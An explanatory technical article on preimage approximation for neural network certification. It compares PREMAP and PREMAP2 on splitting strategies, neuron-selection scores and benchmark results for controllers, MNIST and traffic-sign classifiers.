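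The last column is the idea behind PREMAP's smoothed score. Zhang and colleagues keep the procedure of trying every feature but replace the count of points inside the polytopes with a sum of sigmoids,

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(C')}{N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma\Big(\min_i \underline{g}_i^{\,l}(x_j)\Big) + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma\Big(\min_i \underline{g}_i^{\,r}(x_j)\Big)\right),$$

where $l$ and $r$ mark the bounds for the two halves. A point whose smallest bound is −1 contributes 0.27, and a point at −4 contributes 0.02. The score therefore rises when a cut brings the bounds closer to zero, even if no point has crossed into a polytope yet. In the example, it selects $x_1$. For over-approximations, PREMAP uses the upper bounds and picks the cut with the smallest sum. Unlike slope tuning, the choice of feature needs no gradient, so the formula can keep the exact minimum.

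Zhang and colleagues compared this score with the volume rule on the three controllers. For under-approximations, the score reduced the number of polytopes by 43.6% and the time by 51.0% on average. For over-approximations, the average reductions were 50.8% and 49.6%. The largest reductions for under-approximations were on Lunarlander, at 80.8% for polytopes and 81.2% for time. If the averages are plain means over the three controllers, the reductions on the other two averaged about 25% for polytopes and 36% for time.

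The experiments don't directly compare the smoothed score with the longest edge. In the 2023 table, the volume rule took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as the longest edge on the controllers, so halving its time would make the greedy approach faster. This is only an extrapolation, because the two papers used different input regions and much of the average saving came from one task. The greedy approach also still has to try every feature. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the program would need 1,568 candidate polytopes per cut, and Zhang and colleagues note that this can easily exceed the memory of a graphics processor.

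### Results on parking, collision avoidance and controllers

For parking and VCAS, Zhang and colleagues set a target coverage of 0.90 for under-approximations and 1.10 for over-approximations. The VCAS test fixes one of the four inputs, the intruder's climb rate, and varies the relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation.

The under-approximations needed only 4 polytopes for parking and 15 for VCAS on average, and took about 1 and 11 seconds respectively. The over-approximations needed 4 polytopes and 1.1 seconds for parking, with a coverage of 1.081, and one polytope and 1.0 second for VCAS, with a coverage of 1.041. Linear relaxation was therefore accurate enough on these small networks without much splitting.

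The controllers are harder. Cartpole has four inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Lunarlander has eight inputs and the same hidden layers, and Dubinsrejoin has eight inputs and two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Zhang and colleagues widened one feature of the input region step by step: the pole's angular velocity for Cartpole, the vertical velocity for Lunarlander and the vertical position of the following aircraft for Dubinsrejoin. Every run reached its target of 0.75 or 1.25 within the limit of 1,000 iterations.

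| Controller | Range of the widened feature | Under: polytopes | Time (s) | Over: polytopes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | −2 to −1 | 25 | 13.3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| | −2 to −0.5 | 42 | 19.7 | 8 | 5.8 |
| | −2 to 0 | 66 | 30.6 | 22 | 11.5 |
| Lunarlander | −1 to 0 | 18 | 14.5 | 1 | 2.4 |
| | −2 to 0 | 67 | 48.5 | 23 | 19.2 |
| | −4 to 0 | 97 | 76.2 | 90 | 72.3 |
| Dubinsrejoin | −0.1 to 0.1 | 211 | 182.8 | 20 | 18.7 |
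| | −0.2 to 0.2 | 409 | 323.8 | 23 | 24.8 |
| | −0.3 to 0.3 | 677 | 589.9 | 43 | 41.5 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the number of polytopes in an under-approximation grows roughly linearly with the size of the region. This fits Dubinsrejoin best, where a region three times as wide needed 3.2 times as many polytopes. Cartpole needed 2.6 times as many for twice the width, and Lunarlander 5.4 times as many for four times the width. But each test widens only one feature. If all eight features of Dubinsrejoin doubled in width, the volume would grow by a factor of 256, and the table gives no reason to expect the number of polytopes to stay manageable.

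Runtime is roughly proportional to the number of polytopes, because each cut adds one subregion and takes about the same amount of work. On Dubinsrejoin, each polytope in the under-approximation took between 0.8 and 0.9 seconds at every width.

### The price of higher coverage

The results above are for fixed targets, but Zhang and colleagues also varied the target for under-approximations from 0.50 to 0.90 and counted the polytopes. The count rises roughly linearly for Cartpole, but much more steeply for Dubinsrejoin as the target approaches 1. They attribute the steeper rise to Dubinsrejoin's larger network and greater number of output constraints.

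A coverage target is stricter for each bound when the output region has more inequalities. Cartpole has one inequality. Dubinsrejoin has six, because the first of four options must win for both the rudder and the throttle. An under-approximation contains a point only if all six lower bounds are non-negative there. If the bounds failed independently, each could miss at most 4.7% of the preimage for a total coverage of 0.75, and at most 1.7% for a coverage of 0.90. With a single inequality, the bound could miss 25% and 10%. Real bounds don't fail independently, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

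How much a cut recovers also depends on where the missing volume is. Early cuts can recover large parts of the preimage where the bounds were only slightly too low. Later, most of the missing volume lies in a thin layer along the preimage's boundary, spread over many subregions, so each cut recovers only a little. The priority rule finds the largest remaining gap, but it can't help much when all the gaps are small.

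A run on a difficult region can reach the iteration limit with mediocre coverage. The 2023 experiments by Zhang and colleagues used the volume rule and a different input region. Their widest Dubinsrejoin test stopped after 1,267 seconds with 1,002 polytopes and a coverage of 0.576. The result was still a valid under-approximation.

### Why over-approximations usually need fewer pieces

In every row of the controller table, the over-approximation needed fewer polytopes than the under-approximation, often far fewer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the bounds of the subregions. An over-approximating polytope would often extend beyond its box, but the sides of the box automatically cut off the excess. This doesn't help an under-approximation, because its constraints have to be stricter than the sides of the box.

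If a subregion lies wholly inside the preimage, its over-approximation is the entire subregion, which is exact however loose the bounds are. Its under-approximation is exact only if the bounds prove that every point in the subregion belongs to the preimage. If a subregion lies wholly outside the preimage, its under-approximation is empty and therefore exact, but its over-approximation is exact only if the bounds prove that no point belongs.

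Over-approximation should take less computation when the preimage fills most of the input box. If the preimage fills at least 80% of the box, the whole box has a coverage of at most 1.25 and meets the target without any splitting. If the preimage fills only 10%, the whole box has a coverage of 10, and the program has to rule out most of the box. An under-approximation can start from a coverage of 0 in either case.

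The exceptions in the data are consistent with this, although Zhang and colleagues don't report how much of each region the preimage fills. On the widest Lunarlander region, the two kinds of approximation needed almost the same number of polytopes, 90 and 97. For another VCAS advisory, over-approximation needed 191 polytopes and took 107.8 seconds on one of the nine networks, compared with the single polytope reported above.

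## What does splitting on a ReLU do, and what shape does it leave in the input space?

Halving the range of one pixel in a 784-pixel image changes very little inside the network, so input splitting makes slow progress on images. PREMAP's alternative is ReLU splitting, which uses the same refinement loop, priorities and stopping rule but makes a different cut.

### The split neuron becomes exact

Let $z(x)$ be the pre-activation of the chosen unstable neuron, written as a function of the network's input. The split replaces a subregion $C'$ by two pieces,

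$$C'_+ = \{x \in C' : z(x) \ge 0\}, \qquad C'_- = \{x \in C' : z(x) < 0\}.$$

On $C'_+$ the neuron outputs $z(x)$, and on $C'_-$ it outputs 0. Both expressions are exact, so the backward pass no longer substitutes a lower line or a chord for this neuron.

How much this helps depends on the sign of the neuron's coefficient in the pass. In an under-approximation, a neuron with a negative coefficient uses the chord, and the split removes the chord's error. A neuron with a positive coefficient uses the lower line $\alpha z$. The exact lines have slopes 1 and 0, which were already available for this lower line before the split, so the gain is that each side can now have its own slope.

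If a program splits every unstable neuron, the bounds equal the network's output on every piece. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that their procedure can always decide whether a claim such as "the output is right on at least 90% of this region" is true, if it runs long enough. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, as in the exact method, so the proof doesn't guarantee an answer in a practical amount of time.

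### Tighter bounds on the other neurons

A split also restricts the inputs, which should narrow the ranges of other neurons. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both range from −1 to 1, and one neuron has the pre-activation $x_1 - x_2 - 1$. On its positive side, $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1$, which narrows the range of a second neuron's pre-activation, $x_1 + x_2$, from $[-2, 2]$ to $[-1, 1]$.

The standard bounding pass misses this improvement because it still computes ranges over the box. The split changes only the line used for the split neuron, so the second neuron keeps its range of −2 to 2. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a paper on ordinary verification, identifies this as a general weakness of bound propagation. Its illustration also uses $x + y$, but its split constraint, $x - y \ge 0$, leaves the range of $x + y$ unchanged.

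Recomputing ranges in this way can even make them wider. Take a second-layer neuron with $z = x_2 - \max(x_1, 0)$, which ranges from −2 to 1. On the side where the first-layer neuron is active, the expression becomes $x_2 - x_1$, which ranges from −2 to 2 over the box. The upper limit rises because the new range is computed without the condition $x_1 \ge 0$. A program therefore has to keep the old limit when it is tighter.

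Input splitting avoids this problem because both halves are boxes. After a ReLU split, linear programming could recover the lost information by finding the smallest and largest pre-activation of each neuron subject to the split constraint. Zhang and colleagues reject this because it takes too much computation, with two linear programs per neuron. Their MNIST network has 600 hidden neurons, so each new subregion would require 1,200 linear programs.

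Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the exact line can tighten the linear bounds for other neurons. The 2025 paper, however, says that the earlier method used only the exact line and did not update the other neurons' intermediate bounds, although it calls updating them "potentially more impactful".

### Flat and bent boundaries

A polytope must have flat sides. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the boundary $z(x) = 0$ is flat because $z$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The program can therefore add $z(x) \ge 0$ to one polytope's list of inequalities and $z(x) \le 0$ to the other's. Together, the two polytopes cover the whole region being split, and they overlap at most on the dividing plane.

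Zhang and colleagues plot a parking example of this simple kind. The dividing line, $x_2 = -0.99x_1 + 0.97$, runs almost diagonally across the square of lot 1. They note that it is the exact function of the selected neuron.

In deeper layers, $z$ passes through earlier ReLUs, so it is only piecewise linear. The boundary bends wherever it crosses the switching point of an earlier neuron. For example, on the box where both inputs run from −1 to 1, the boundary of the neuron $z = x_2 - \max(x_1, 0)$ follows the horizontal axis for negative $x_1$ and then turns upwards along the diagonal, so no single linear inequality describes either side.

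A program can replace the bent boundary with linear bounds on $z$, which it obtains from the same kind of backward pass:

$$\underline{z}(x) \le z(x) \le \overline{z}(x) \qquad \text{for all } x \in C'.$$

For an under-approximation, each side needs a particular one of these bounds. The lower bound $\underline{g}_+$ for the positive side holds only where $z(x) \ge 0$, so every point in that side's polytope must satisfy this condition. The inequality $\underline{z}(x) \ge 0$ guarantees it, because $z(x)$ is at least as large as $\underline{z}(x)$. The inequality $\overline{z}(x) \ge 0$ does not, because $z(x)$ may be smaller than $\overline{z}(x)$. On the negative side the roles are reversed, and the program has to add $\overline{z}(x) \le 0$. The two polytopes are

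$$\underline{T}_+ = \{x \in C' : \underline{g}_{+}(x) \ge 0,\ \underline{z}(x) \ge 0\}, \qquad \underline{T}_- = \{x \in C' : \underline{g}_{-}(x) \ge 0,\ \overline{z}(x) \le 0\},$$

where $\underline{g}$ stands for all the output constraints at once.

These polytopes can only meet where both bounds on $z$ are zero, so they are disjoint. But they leave out a band of inputs,

$$\{x \in C' : \underline{z}(x) < 0 < \overline{z}(x)\},$$

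where the linear bounds cannot determine the sign of $z$. Inputs in the band belong to neither polytope, even if the network classifies them correctly by a wide margin.

In the example, the chord of the inner ReLU gives $\underline{z}(x) = x_2 - (x_1 + 1)/2$, and a lower line with slope 1/2 gives $\overline{z}(x) = x_2 - x_1/2$. The band lies between two parallel lines half a unit apart vertically, and its area is 1, a quarter of the box's area. Tuning the lower line's slope tilts one edge of the band but leaves its area at 1.

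### What the band costs

To see the effect on coverage, let the output condition be

$$g(x) = c - \max(z(x), 0) \ge 0$$

for this same neuron, with $c = 0.1$ or $c = 0.9$. Without a split, the chord of the outer ReLU is $(z + 2)/3$, because $z$ ranges from −2 to 1. The table compares the coverage of the undivided polytope with two ways of using the split. The first uses the linear constraints above. The second keeps the true, bent boundary between the pieces. The slopes are the best available in each case.

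| $c$ | No split | Split with linear constraints | Split with the true boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.746 | 0.967 |
| 0.9 | 0.873 | 0.721 | 0.977 |

For $c = 0.1$, the split is very useful despite the band. For $c = 0.9$, the undivided polytope already covered most of the preimage, and splitting with linear constraints reduces coverage because it loses more of the preimage in the band than it recovers elsewhere.

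This qualifies the earlier result that a split never reduces the covered volume. The proof by Zhang and colleagues compares the polytopes on the two true subregions, $C'_+$ and $C'_-$. For input splits and first-layer ReLU splits, these subregions have flat boundaries, so the proof applies to the final polytopes. For splits on deeper neurons, the proof applies only if the description keeps the bent boundary.

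A third polytope could recover some of the loss. The bounds from before the split hold for both signs of $z$, so a program can apply them inside the band. In the example with $c = 0.9$, this recovers the whole band and raises the coverage to 0.978. With $c = 0.1$ it recovers nothing, because nothing can be proved there from those bounds. In general, this removes the risk that a split lowers the coverage, but the approximation needs an extra polytope.

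The order of splits matters too. If the program first splits the inner neuron at $x_1 = 0$, then $z$ is $x_2$ on one half and $x_2 - x_1$ on the other. Both are linear, so a later split on $z$ leaves no band. Three splits then give four polytopes that together equal the preimage exactly. The band comes from splitting a deep neuron while earlier ones are still unstable, which is another factor in choosing which neuron to split.

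PREMAP2, the algorithm in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, instead divides both the subregion and its samples by the true sign of $z$, with no linear dividing plane. The resulting sets are sound and disjoint, and they leave out no band of inputs. But after a deep split they are not strictly polytopes, because checking whether an input belongs to a piece requires evaluating the split neurons.

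### Over-approximations overlap

In an over-approximation, the positive side's polytope has to contain every preimage point with $z(x) \ge 0$. All of these points satisfy $\overline{z}(x) \ge 0$, so adding this inequality excludes none of them. For the same reason, the negative side adds $\underline{z}(x) \le 0$. The two sides have swapped the bounds they used in the under-approximation.

Both sides now include whatever part of the band their output constraints allow, so the polytopes can overlap. Their union is still a valid over-approximation, but adding their volumes counts the overlap twice. In the example with $c = 0.1$, the two polytopes have areas of 3 and 1.19, which add up to 4.19. This is more than the area of the whole box, while the union has an area of 3.19. A separate polytope for the band, again with the undivided bounds, would give the same union in three disjoint parts.

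### Is any plane between the bounds a valid cut?

The PREMAP paper describes adding linear bounds on $z$ to the polytopes to make them disjoint. Zhang and colleagues state that any linear function between the lower and upper bounds is also a valid dividing plane. Let $p(x)$ be such a function, with $p(x) \ge 0$ on one side and $p(x) \le 0$ on the other. The two pieces are disjoint and together fill the subregion, so no band is lost, but this does not make the approximation sound.

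Splitting on the sign of $p$ can put the wrong points in the under-approximation, because $p$ and $z$ can have different signs. Take $c = 0.1$ and the plane halfway between the bounds, $p(x) = x_2 - x_1/2 - 1/4$. At the point $(0, 0.2)$, $p$ is −0.05, so the point falls on the negative side. The bound there treats the neuron as inactive and gives $g \ge 0.1$, which puts the point in the under-approximation. But $z$ is 0.2 and $g$ is −0.1, so the point doesn't belong there. Such inputs make up 1.8% of the negative side's polytope.

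An over-approximation can fail in the same way. If we reverse the output condition to $\max(z, 0) - 0.1 \ge 0$, the point $(0, 0.2)$ belongs to the preimage. The approximation misses it because the negative side's polytope is empty, since an inactive neuron would give an output of −0.1, and the positive side's polytope excludes the point, since $p$ is negative there.

The statement does hold in some cases. For a first-layer neuron, the two bounds can both equal $z$, so there is only one plane to choose. It also holds in an under-approximation if the split neuron has a positive coefficient in every output constraint and the program adds nothing else that depends on the sign of $z$. The exact lines are then ordinary lower lines, valid for either sign. If a coefficient is negative, this is no longer guaranteed. For a deep neuron in general, a sound polytope needs the inequalities derived above.

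### Carrying the split into the bounds

Wang and colleagues found a way to use the split constraint in the backward pass without solving linear programs, and PREMAP adopts it. The method gives each split neuron a Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative number $\beta$ that sets the constraint's weight relative to the rest of the expression.

Suppose the pass has reached the layer of the split neuron $j$ and holds a linear expression in that layer's pre-activations, $\underline{A}z + \underline{b}$, which lies below $g$. It then continues with

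$$g \ge \underline{A}z + \underline{b} - \beta z_j \quad \text{where } z_j \ge 0, \qquad g \ge \underline{A}z + \underline{b} + \beta z_j \quad \text{where } z_j \le 0.$$

In both cases the extra term is zero or negative on the side in question, so the expression remains a lower bound there for any $\beta \ge 0$. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives the ordinary bound. PREMAP tunes $\beta$ together with the slopes, and imperfect tuning can't make the bound invalid on that side. On the wrong side, the extra term is positive and can push the expression above $g$, which is another reason the dividing plane has to be consistent with the true sign.

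Lowering the bound on part of the box can improve a verifier's result, because only the minimum over the whole box counts. Let the input run from −1 to 1, let the first-layer neuron be $z = x$, and suppose the lower bound on its positive side is $\underline{g}(x) = x$. The minimum over the box is −1, at a point that the split has excluded. With $\beta = 1$ the bound becomes 0 everywhere, which proves $g \ge 0$ on the positive side.

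A preimage method gains nothing here, because its polytope already includes the inequality $x \ge 0$ and the original bound was non-negative everywhere on that side. The same is true for every first-layer neuron. Since $z_j$ is exactly linear in the input, the new bound at a point $x$ is the old bound minus $\beta z_j(x)$, so the new bound is never higher than the old one on the positive side. The same applies on the negative side, so the best choice in this pass is $\beta = 0$. A first-layer multiplier can still help indirectly if the program also uses it to compute the ranges of later neurons. Wang and colleagues do this, but in the PREMAP paper's equations $\beta$ appears only in the pass for $g$.

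For a deeper neuron, the extra term still has to pass through earlier ReLUs, and it changes their coefficients on the way. If it cancels part of the coefficient of an unstable neuron, it also cancels part of that neuron's relaxation error. Let both inputs again run from −1 to 1, write $r = \max(x_1, 0)$, and take

$$z = x_2 - 2r, \qquad g = \tfrac{1}{2} - r.$$

The output does not depend on the split neuron at all, so making that neuron exact achieves nothing. On the positive side, the chord for $r$ gives $\underline{g}(x) = -x_1/2$, which is non-negative only for $x_1 \le 0$. This covers 80% of the preimage on that side. With $\beta = 1/2$, the expression becomes

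$$\tfrac{1}{2} - r - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2 - 2r) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2.$$

The two terms in $r$ cancel, so no relaxation is necessary. The resulting bound is non-negative on the whole box, so the coverage on the positive side rises to 1. For instance, at $(0.2, 0.5)$, where the true output is 0.3, the bound rises from −0.1 to 0.25. The bound is tighter because the multiplier incorporates the constraint that $r$ cannot exceed $x_2/2$ on this side.

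If the polytope must also satisfy the linear constraint $\underline{z}(x) \ge 0$, it loses everything the split gained in this example, because all of that gain lies inside the band. The constraint is $x_2 \ge x_1 + 1$, which only points with $x_1 \le 0$ satisfy, and the ordinary bound already covered those points.

For neurons in the second hidden layer, the multiplier can help only where the linear bounds leave the sign of $z$ open. Where $\underline{z}(x) \ge 0$, adding $\beta\underline{z}(x)$ back to a bound computed with $\beta > 0$ cannot lower that bound. The sum relaxes $g$ in two separate parts, and relaxing $g$ as a whole, with suitable slopes and $\beta = 0$, gives a bound at least as high. In later layers the errors pass through several relaxations and this argument no longer holds, so a gain outside the band is possible.

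### Results on MNIST

Zhang and colleagues tested ReLU splitting on an MNIST classifier with six hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Each input region contained every permitted variation of a given image. In one set of tests, every pixel could change by up to a set limit. This is called $L_\infty$ noise because it restricts the largest change to any single pixel. In the other set, pixels inside a rectangular patch could take any value and the rest stayed fixed. The target coverage for the under-approximations was 0.75.

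| Input region | Polytopes without β | With β | Coverage without β | With β | Time without β (s) | With β (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.06 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Noise 0.07 | 247 | 40 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 130.7 | 29.0 |
| Noise 0.08 | 522 | 290 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 305.9 | 218.5 |
| Noise 0.09 | 733 | 563 | 0.165 | 0.751 | 507.1 | 365.6 |
| Patch 3 × 3, centre | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
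| Patch 4 × 4, centre | 678 | 678 | 0.382 | 0.427 | 456.0 | 514.3 |
| Patch 7 × 7, corner | 7 | 7 | 0.842 | 0.861 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Patch 8 × 7, corner | 956 | 954 | 0.033 | 0.214 | 488.8 | 676.7 |

Even without multipliers, ReLU splitting reached the target for noise up to 0.08. Raising the noise limit from 0.06 to 0.07 widens all 784 pixel ranges by a sixth, which multiplies the volume of the input region by about $10^{52}$. The number of polytopes rose steeply, from 2 to 247, but by a far smaller factor than the volume.

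The multipliers made the largest difference on noise. At 0.07 they cut the number of polytopes by 84% and the time by 78%. At 0.09 they raised the coverage from 0.165 to 0.751, which made a failed run succeed. The improvement of "up to 58.6%" in the paper's introduction matches the difference between these two coverages, so it describes the most favourable row, not a typical gain.

On patches the gains were small. The two easier patches had already reached the target, and neither of the harder ones reached it with or without $\beta$. On the 8 × 7 patch, coverage rose from 0.033 to 0.214, but the run took 38% longer. Zhang and colleagues explain that arbitrary pixel values make many more neurons unstable, so the run uses up its iterations. They also suggest that central patches are harder than corner patches because central pixels influence the output more. The number of free inputs alone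 doesn't determine the difficulty, since the 4 × 4 patch has only 16 and was harder than noise of 0.08 on all 784 inputs.

The paper does not specify whether these coverage figures exclude the band around each deep split. If the figures come from counting sampled points by the true sign of each neuron, they describe pieces with bent boundaries, and polytopes with sound linear constraints would cover less. Some of the gain from $\beta$ could then come from inputs that those polytopes exclude.

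For over-approximations, using the multipliers changed neither the number of polytopes nor the coverage at any of four patch sizes, from 10 × 10 in the centre to 16 × 16 in the corner, and the runs took 6 to 10% longer. The tuned values of $\beta$ almost always stayed close to 0. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that the objective is nearly flat around 0 for over-approximations, so gradient descent would change $\beta$ very little, but they report no experiment that tests this.

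## How should the neuron to split be chosen?

For input splitting on a small controller, PREMAP can try every feature before each cut. This isn't practical for ReLU splitting on images. A classifier with three hidden layers of 300 neurons can have up to 900 unstable neurons, so trying them all would take up to 1,800 candidate polytopes per split. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), a paper on ordinary verification, simulates each candidate split and further splits after it, but only for a preselected set of neurons, because simulating a split on every unstable neuron takes too much computation. PREMAP instead computes a quick score for each unstable neuron and splits the one with the highest score.

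### Scores built for verification

Verifiers already use several scores to choose which neuron to split, and *Learning to Split* (2025) describes four. Sum of Infeasibilities favours neurons whose values in the current relaxed solution violate the ReLU most. Pseudo-Impact measures how effective earlier splits on a neuron were. Polarity favours neurons whose pre-activation bounds are balanced around zero, and BaBSR estimates how much a split would tighten the output bounds. Verifiers use all four in a search that ends when they find a counterexample or prove that none exists.

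A verifier's search would end too early for a preimage method, because it could stop at the first violation in a subregion that lies only partly inside the preimage. The worst-case output is also the wrong target for choosing a split, as it was for tuning the slopes, because a split can add volume without raising the worst-case output.

A network with two neurons shows this. Let both inputs run from −1 to 1, and let

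$$g(x) = 0.5 - 0.1\max(x_1, 0) - \max(x_2 + 0.5,\, 0).$$

Neuron A has pre-activation $x_1$, and neuron B has pre-activation $x_2 + 0.5$. With chords for both, the polytope covers 61.5% of the preimage. The lower bound has its minimum of −1.1 at the corner $(1, 1)$, which is also the true minimum because a chord is exact at its ends. Splitting either neuron therefore leaves the minimum over the whole box at −1.1, so a score that measured only the increase in this minimum would be 0 for both. But splitting A raises the coverage to 65.0%, while splitting B raises it to 97.4%.

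A verifier could still distinguish the neurons by bounding the two sides of each split separately. Where B is inactive, the lower bound never falls below 0.4, so splitting B leaves only the active side to verify. Simpler scores don't capture this difference. One score that Beta-CROWN uses is $\max(-l, 0)$, the distance from a neuron's lower limit to zero. It is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so choosing the neuron with the higher score would wrongly select A.

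### The balance score

Zhang and colleagues choose the neuron that divides the subregion's samples most evenly. If $p$ is the share of samples for which the neuron's pre-activation is positive or zero, the score is

$$\text{balance} = 1 - |2p - 1|.$$

The score is 1 when the samples divide evenly ($p = 0.5$) and 0.2 when 90% of them fall on one side. Polarity also favours balance, but it uses the computed limits $l$ and $u$, which may be far from the values the neuron takes on real inputs.

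Even splits made the samples last longer in the original PREMAP, which drew one fixed set at the start and divided it further with each split. With 10,000 samples, ten successive even splits leave about ten in each subregion, while just three successive 90–10 splits leave about ten in the smallest. PREMAP2 draws new samples when a subregion has too few, so this advantage matters less there.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, by Björklund and colleagues, points out a more basic weakness, which is that balance does not indicate how much the bounds will tighten. In the example, A divides the box in half and scores 1, while B has $p = 0.75$ and scores 0.5. A is therefore chosen, although it has only a tenth of B's weight in the output.

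### Scores that measure the relaxation error

PREMAP2 uses three new scores, called under, area and extra, that estimate how much error a neuron adds to the final bounds. Let $A_k$ be the slope of the linear lower bound on output constraint $k$ with respect to the neuron's pre-activation $z$. When $z$ is negative, the neuron outputs 0 whatever the exact value of $z$, but the linear bound still changes with slope $A_k$. The scores measure this unwanted change:

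$$\text{under} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} |A_k\, l|, \qquad \text{area} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} |A_k|\, l^2, \qquad \text{extra} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |A_k \min(z_j, 0)|}{\#\{j : z_j < 0\}},$$

where $z_j$ is the neuron's pre-activation for sample $j$.

Under is the change in the bound between $z = l$ and $z = 0$. For a single constraint, it equals the largest error that the neuron's relaxation adds on the negative side. This error occurs at $z = 0$ if the relaxation uses the chord and at $z = l$ if it uses the lower line. Area is proportional to the area of the triangle between the sloping bound and the flat true output, so it gives more weight to errors that extend over a long range of $z$. Extra replaces $l$ with the average pre-activation over the samples where it is negative, which makes it less sensitive to a lower limit that no input comes near.

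PREMAP2 also keeps an existing score called gap, the chord's height at zero, $-ul/(u-l)$. With evenly spread samples, the two-neuron network has the following scores.

| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, $\max(-l, 0)$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Balance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gap | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Under | 0.05 | 0.375 |
| Area | 0.05 | 0.188 |
| Extra | 0.025 | 0.188 |
| Coverage after the split | 0.650 | 0.974 |

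The three scores that include $A_k$ select the right neuron. Gap does not, because it measures only the error at the neuron, not how strongly that error affects the output.

Other methods also estimate a neuron's contribution to the final error. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) estimates the effect of a split from the terms associated with the candidate neuron, which needs no extra computation. *BernBRS* (2026), a backward reachability method for networks with polynomial activations instead of ReLUs, scores each neuron by how much of its share of the gap the method tries to close would be removed by a split. Halving the neuron's interval reduces its relaxation width to about a quarter, so the score is three quarters of that share.

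PREMAP2's scores still only roughly indicate volume. None measures whether removing an error would bring new inputs into the polytope, so a large error far outside the preimage raises the score as much as one at the boundary, where it matters. Extra also matches the error from the lower line better than the error from the chord. With the lower line, the error at a negative sample is $|A_k z_j|$, as in the formula. With the chord, it is $|A_k|(z_j - l)$, which is largest near zero, where the formula gives the smallest value. The formula's average equals the chord's average error if the samples are evenly spread between $l$ and 0, but not otherwise.

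### Choosing and weighting the scores

In the latest version of their paper, Björklund and colleagues compare ten candidate scores. Six are in the table. The other four are a soft version of balance, which uses a sigmoid instead of a count, the width of the pre-activation interval, and two scores that compare that interval with the range of values found in the samples. No candidate adds much to the runtime, because the program can reuse stored bounds and needs at most one pass of the samples through the network.

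To find a good combination, they ran PREMAP2 with many random sets of weights on image classifiers and controllers. For each set, they drew ten numbers between −1 and 1, changed the negative ones to 0, and scaled the rest so that the largest was 1. On average, this switches off half the scores. They then measured how fast the coverage improved,

$$\delta = \frac{|\text{first coverage} - \text{final coverage}|}{\text{total time}},$$

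with a limit of five minutes per run, and divided $\delta$ by the best value on the same task. They left out tasks that finished before any split.

Runs that gave weight to area, under or extra tended to improve faster. Runs that relied on balance or on the lower limit tended to improve more slowly, so PREMAP's original score ranks among the worst of the ten. Because these are correlations across mixtures, they show only that balance is worse than the scores it displaces. Balance may still be useful in a mixture, since its soft version appears in several of the best combinations of four or five scores.

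The scores overlap, since three of them contain $A_k$, so their separate trends can't determine the weights. Björklund and colleagues therefore fitted ten kernel ridge regression models, which predict $\delta$ as a smooth function of all ten weights. They evaluated the models with each weight set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives almost ten million combinations. The best combination of two scores had a predicted $\delta$ of 0.804, and the best of three, four and five had 0.832, 0.837 and 0.831. They chose the best set of four:

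$$1.0 \cdot \text{extra} + 0.75 \cdot \text{area} + 0.5 \cdot \text{under} + 0.25 \cdot \text{gap}.$$

Before adding the scores, PREMAP2 divides each by its largest value among the candidate neurons. In the two-neuron example, B's total is then 2.44 and A's is 0.65, so PREMAP2 chooses B even though A has the higher gap score.

The exact weights matter less than the choice of scores. The paper gives an uncertainty of about 0.01 for these predictions, so the data can't reliably separate the best sets of three, four and five scores. For under-approximations alone, the models predict slightly better results for a set without the under score, with area weighted at 1.0, extra at 0.75 and gap at 0.5. For over-approximations, the best predicted $\delta$ is lower, at 0.699, and Björklund and colleagues conclude that the choice of score matters less there.

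### Results on traffic signs

The comparison between PREMAP2 and the original used GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, scaled to 32 × 32 pixels. Each test placed a rectangular patch, from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, at a random position and let its pixels take any colour. With three colour values per pixel, this left 27 to 108 free inputs. The target coverage for under-approximations was 0.9, and each run had a ten-minute limit.

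One classifier was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. The other was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The original PREMAP could not handle convolutional networks, so Björklund and colleagues added support for them. They also ran ProbSpec, a method by Boetius, Leue and Sutter that splits only on inputs. The table covers the hard cases, in which at least one method needed to split.

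| Network | Method | Reached the target | Average coverage | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | PREMAP | 32% | 0.37 | 420 |
| | PREMAP2 | 79% | 0.84 | 146 |
| | ProbSpec | 4% | 0.05 | 540 |
| Convolutional | PREMAP | 30% | 0.31 | 425 |
| | PREMAP2 | 68% | 0.69 | 221 |
| | ProbSpec | 5% | 0.05 | 531 |

PREMAP2 completed more than twice as many hard cases as PREMAP on both networks. Across all cases, including the easy ones, PREMAP2 completed 85% on the fully connected network, compared with 50% for PREMAP, and 70% on the convolutional network, compared with 36%.

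Coverage differed sharply between runs, which the averages don't show. On the fully connected network, 32% of PREMAP's hard runs reached at least 0.9, so the other 68% must have averaged only about 0.1, and most of them had made little progress when time ran out. The runs that PREMAP2 failed to finish on the same network averaged between 0.2 and 0.6. The average times understate the speed difference, because they count every unfinished run as about ten minutes, however much longer it would have needed.

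The convolutional network was harder even though it has fewer parameters. Its first layer alone has 28,800 neurons. The time to compute bounds and the number of possible splits both grow with the number of unstable neurons. Patches near the centre of a traffic sign also took longer than patches near the edge.

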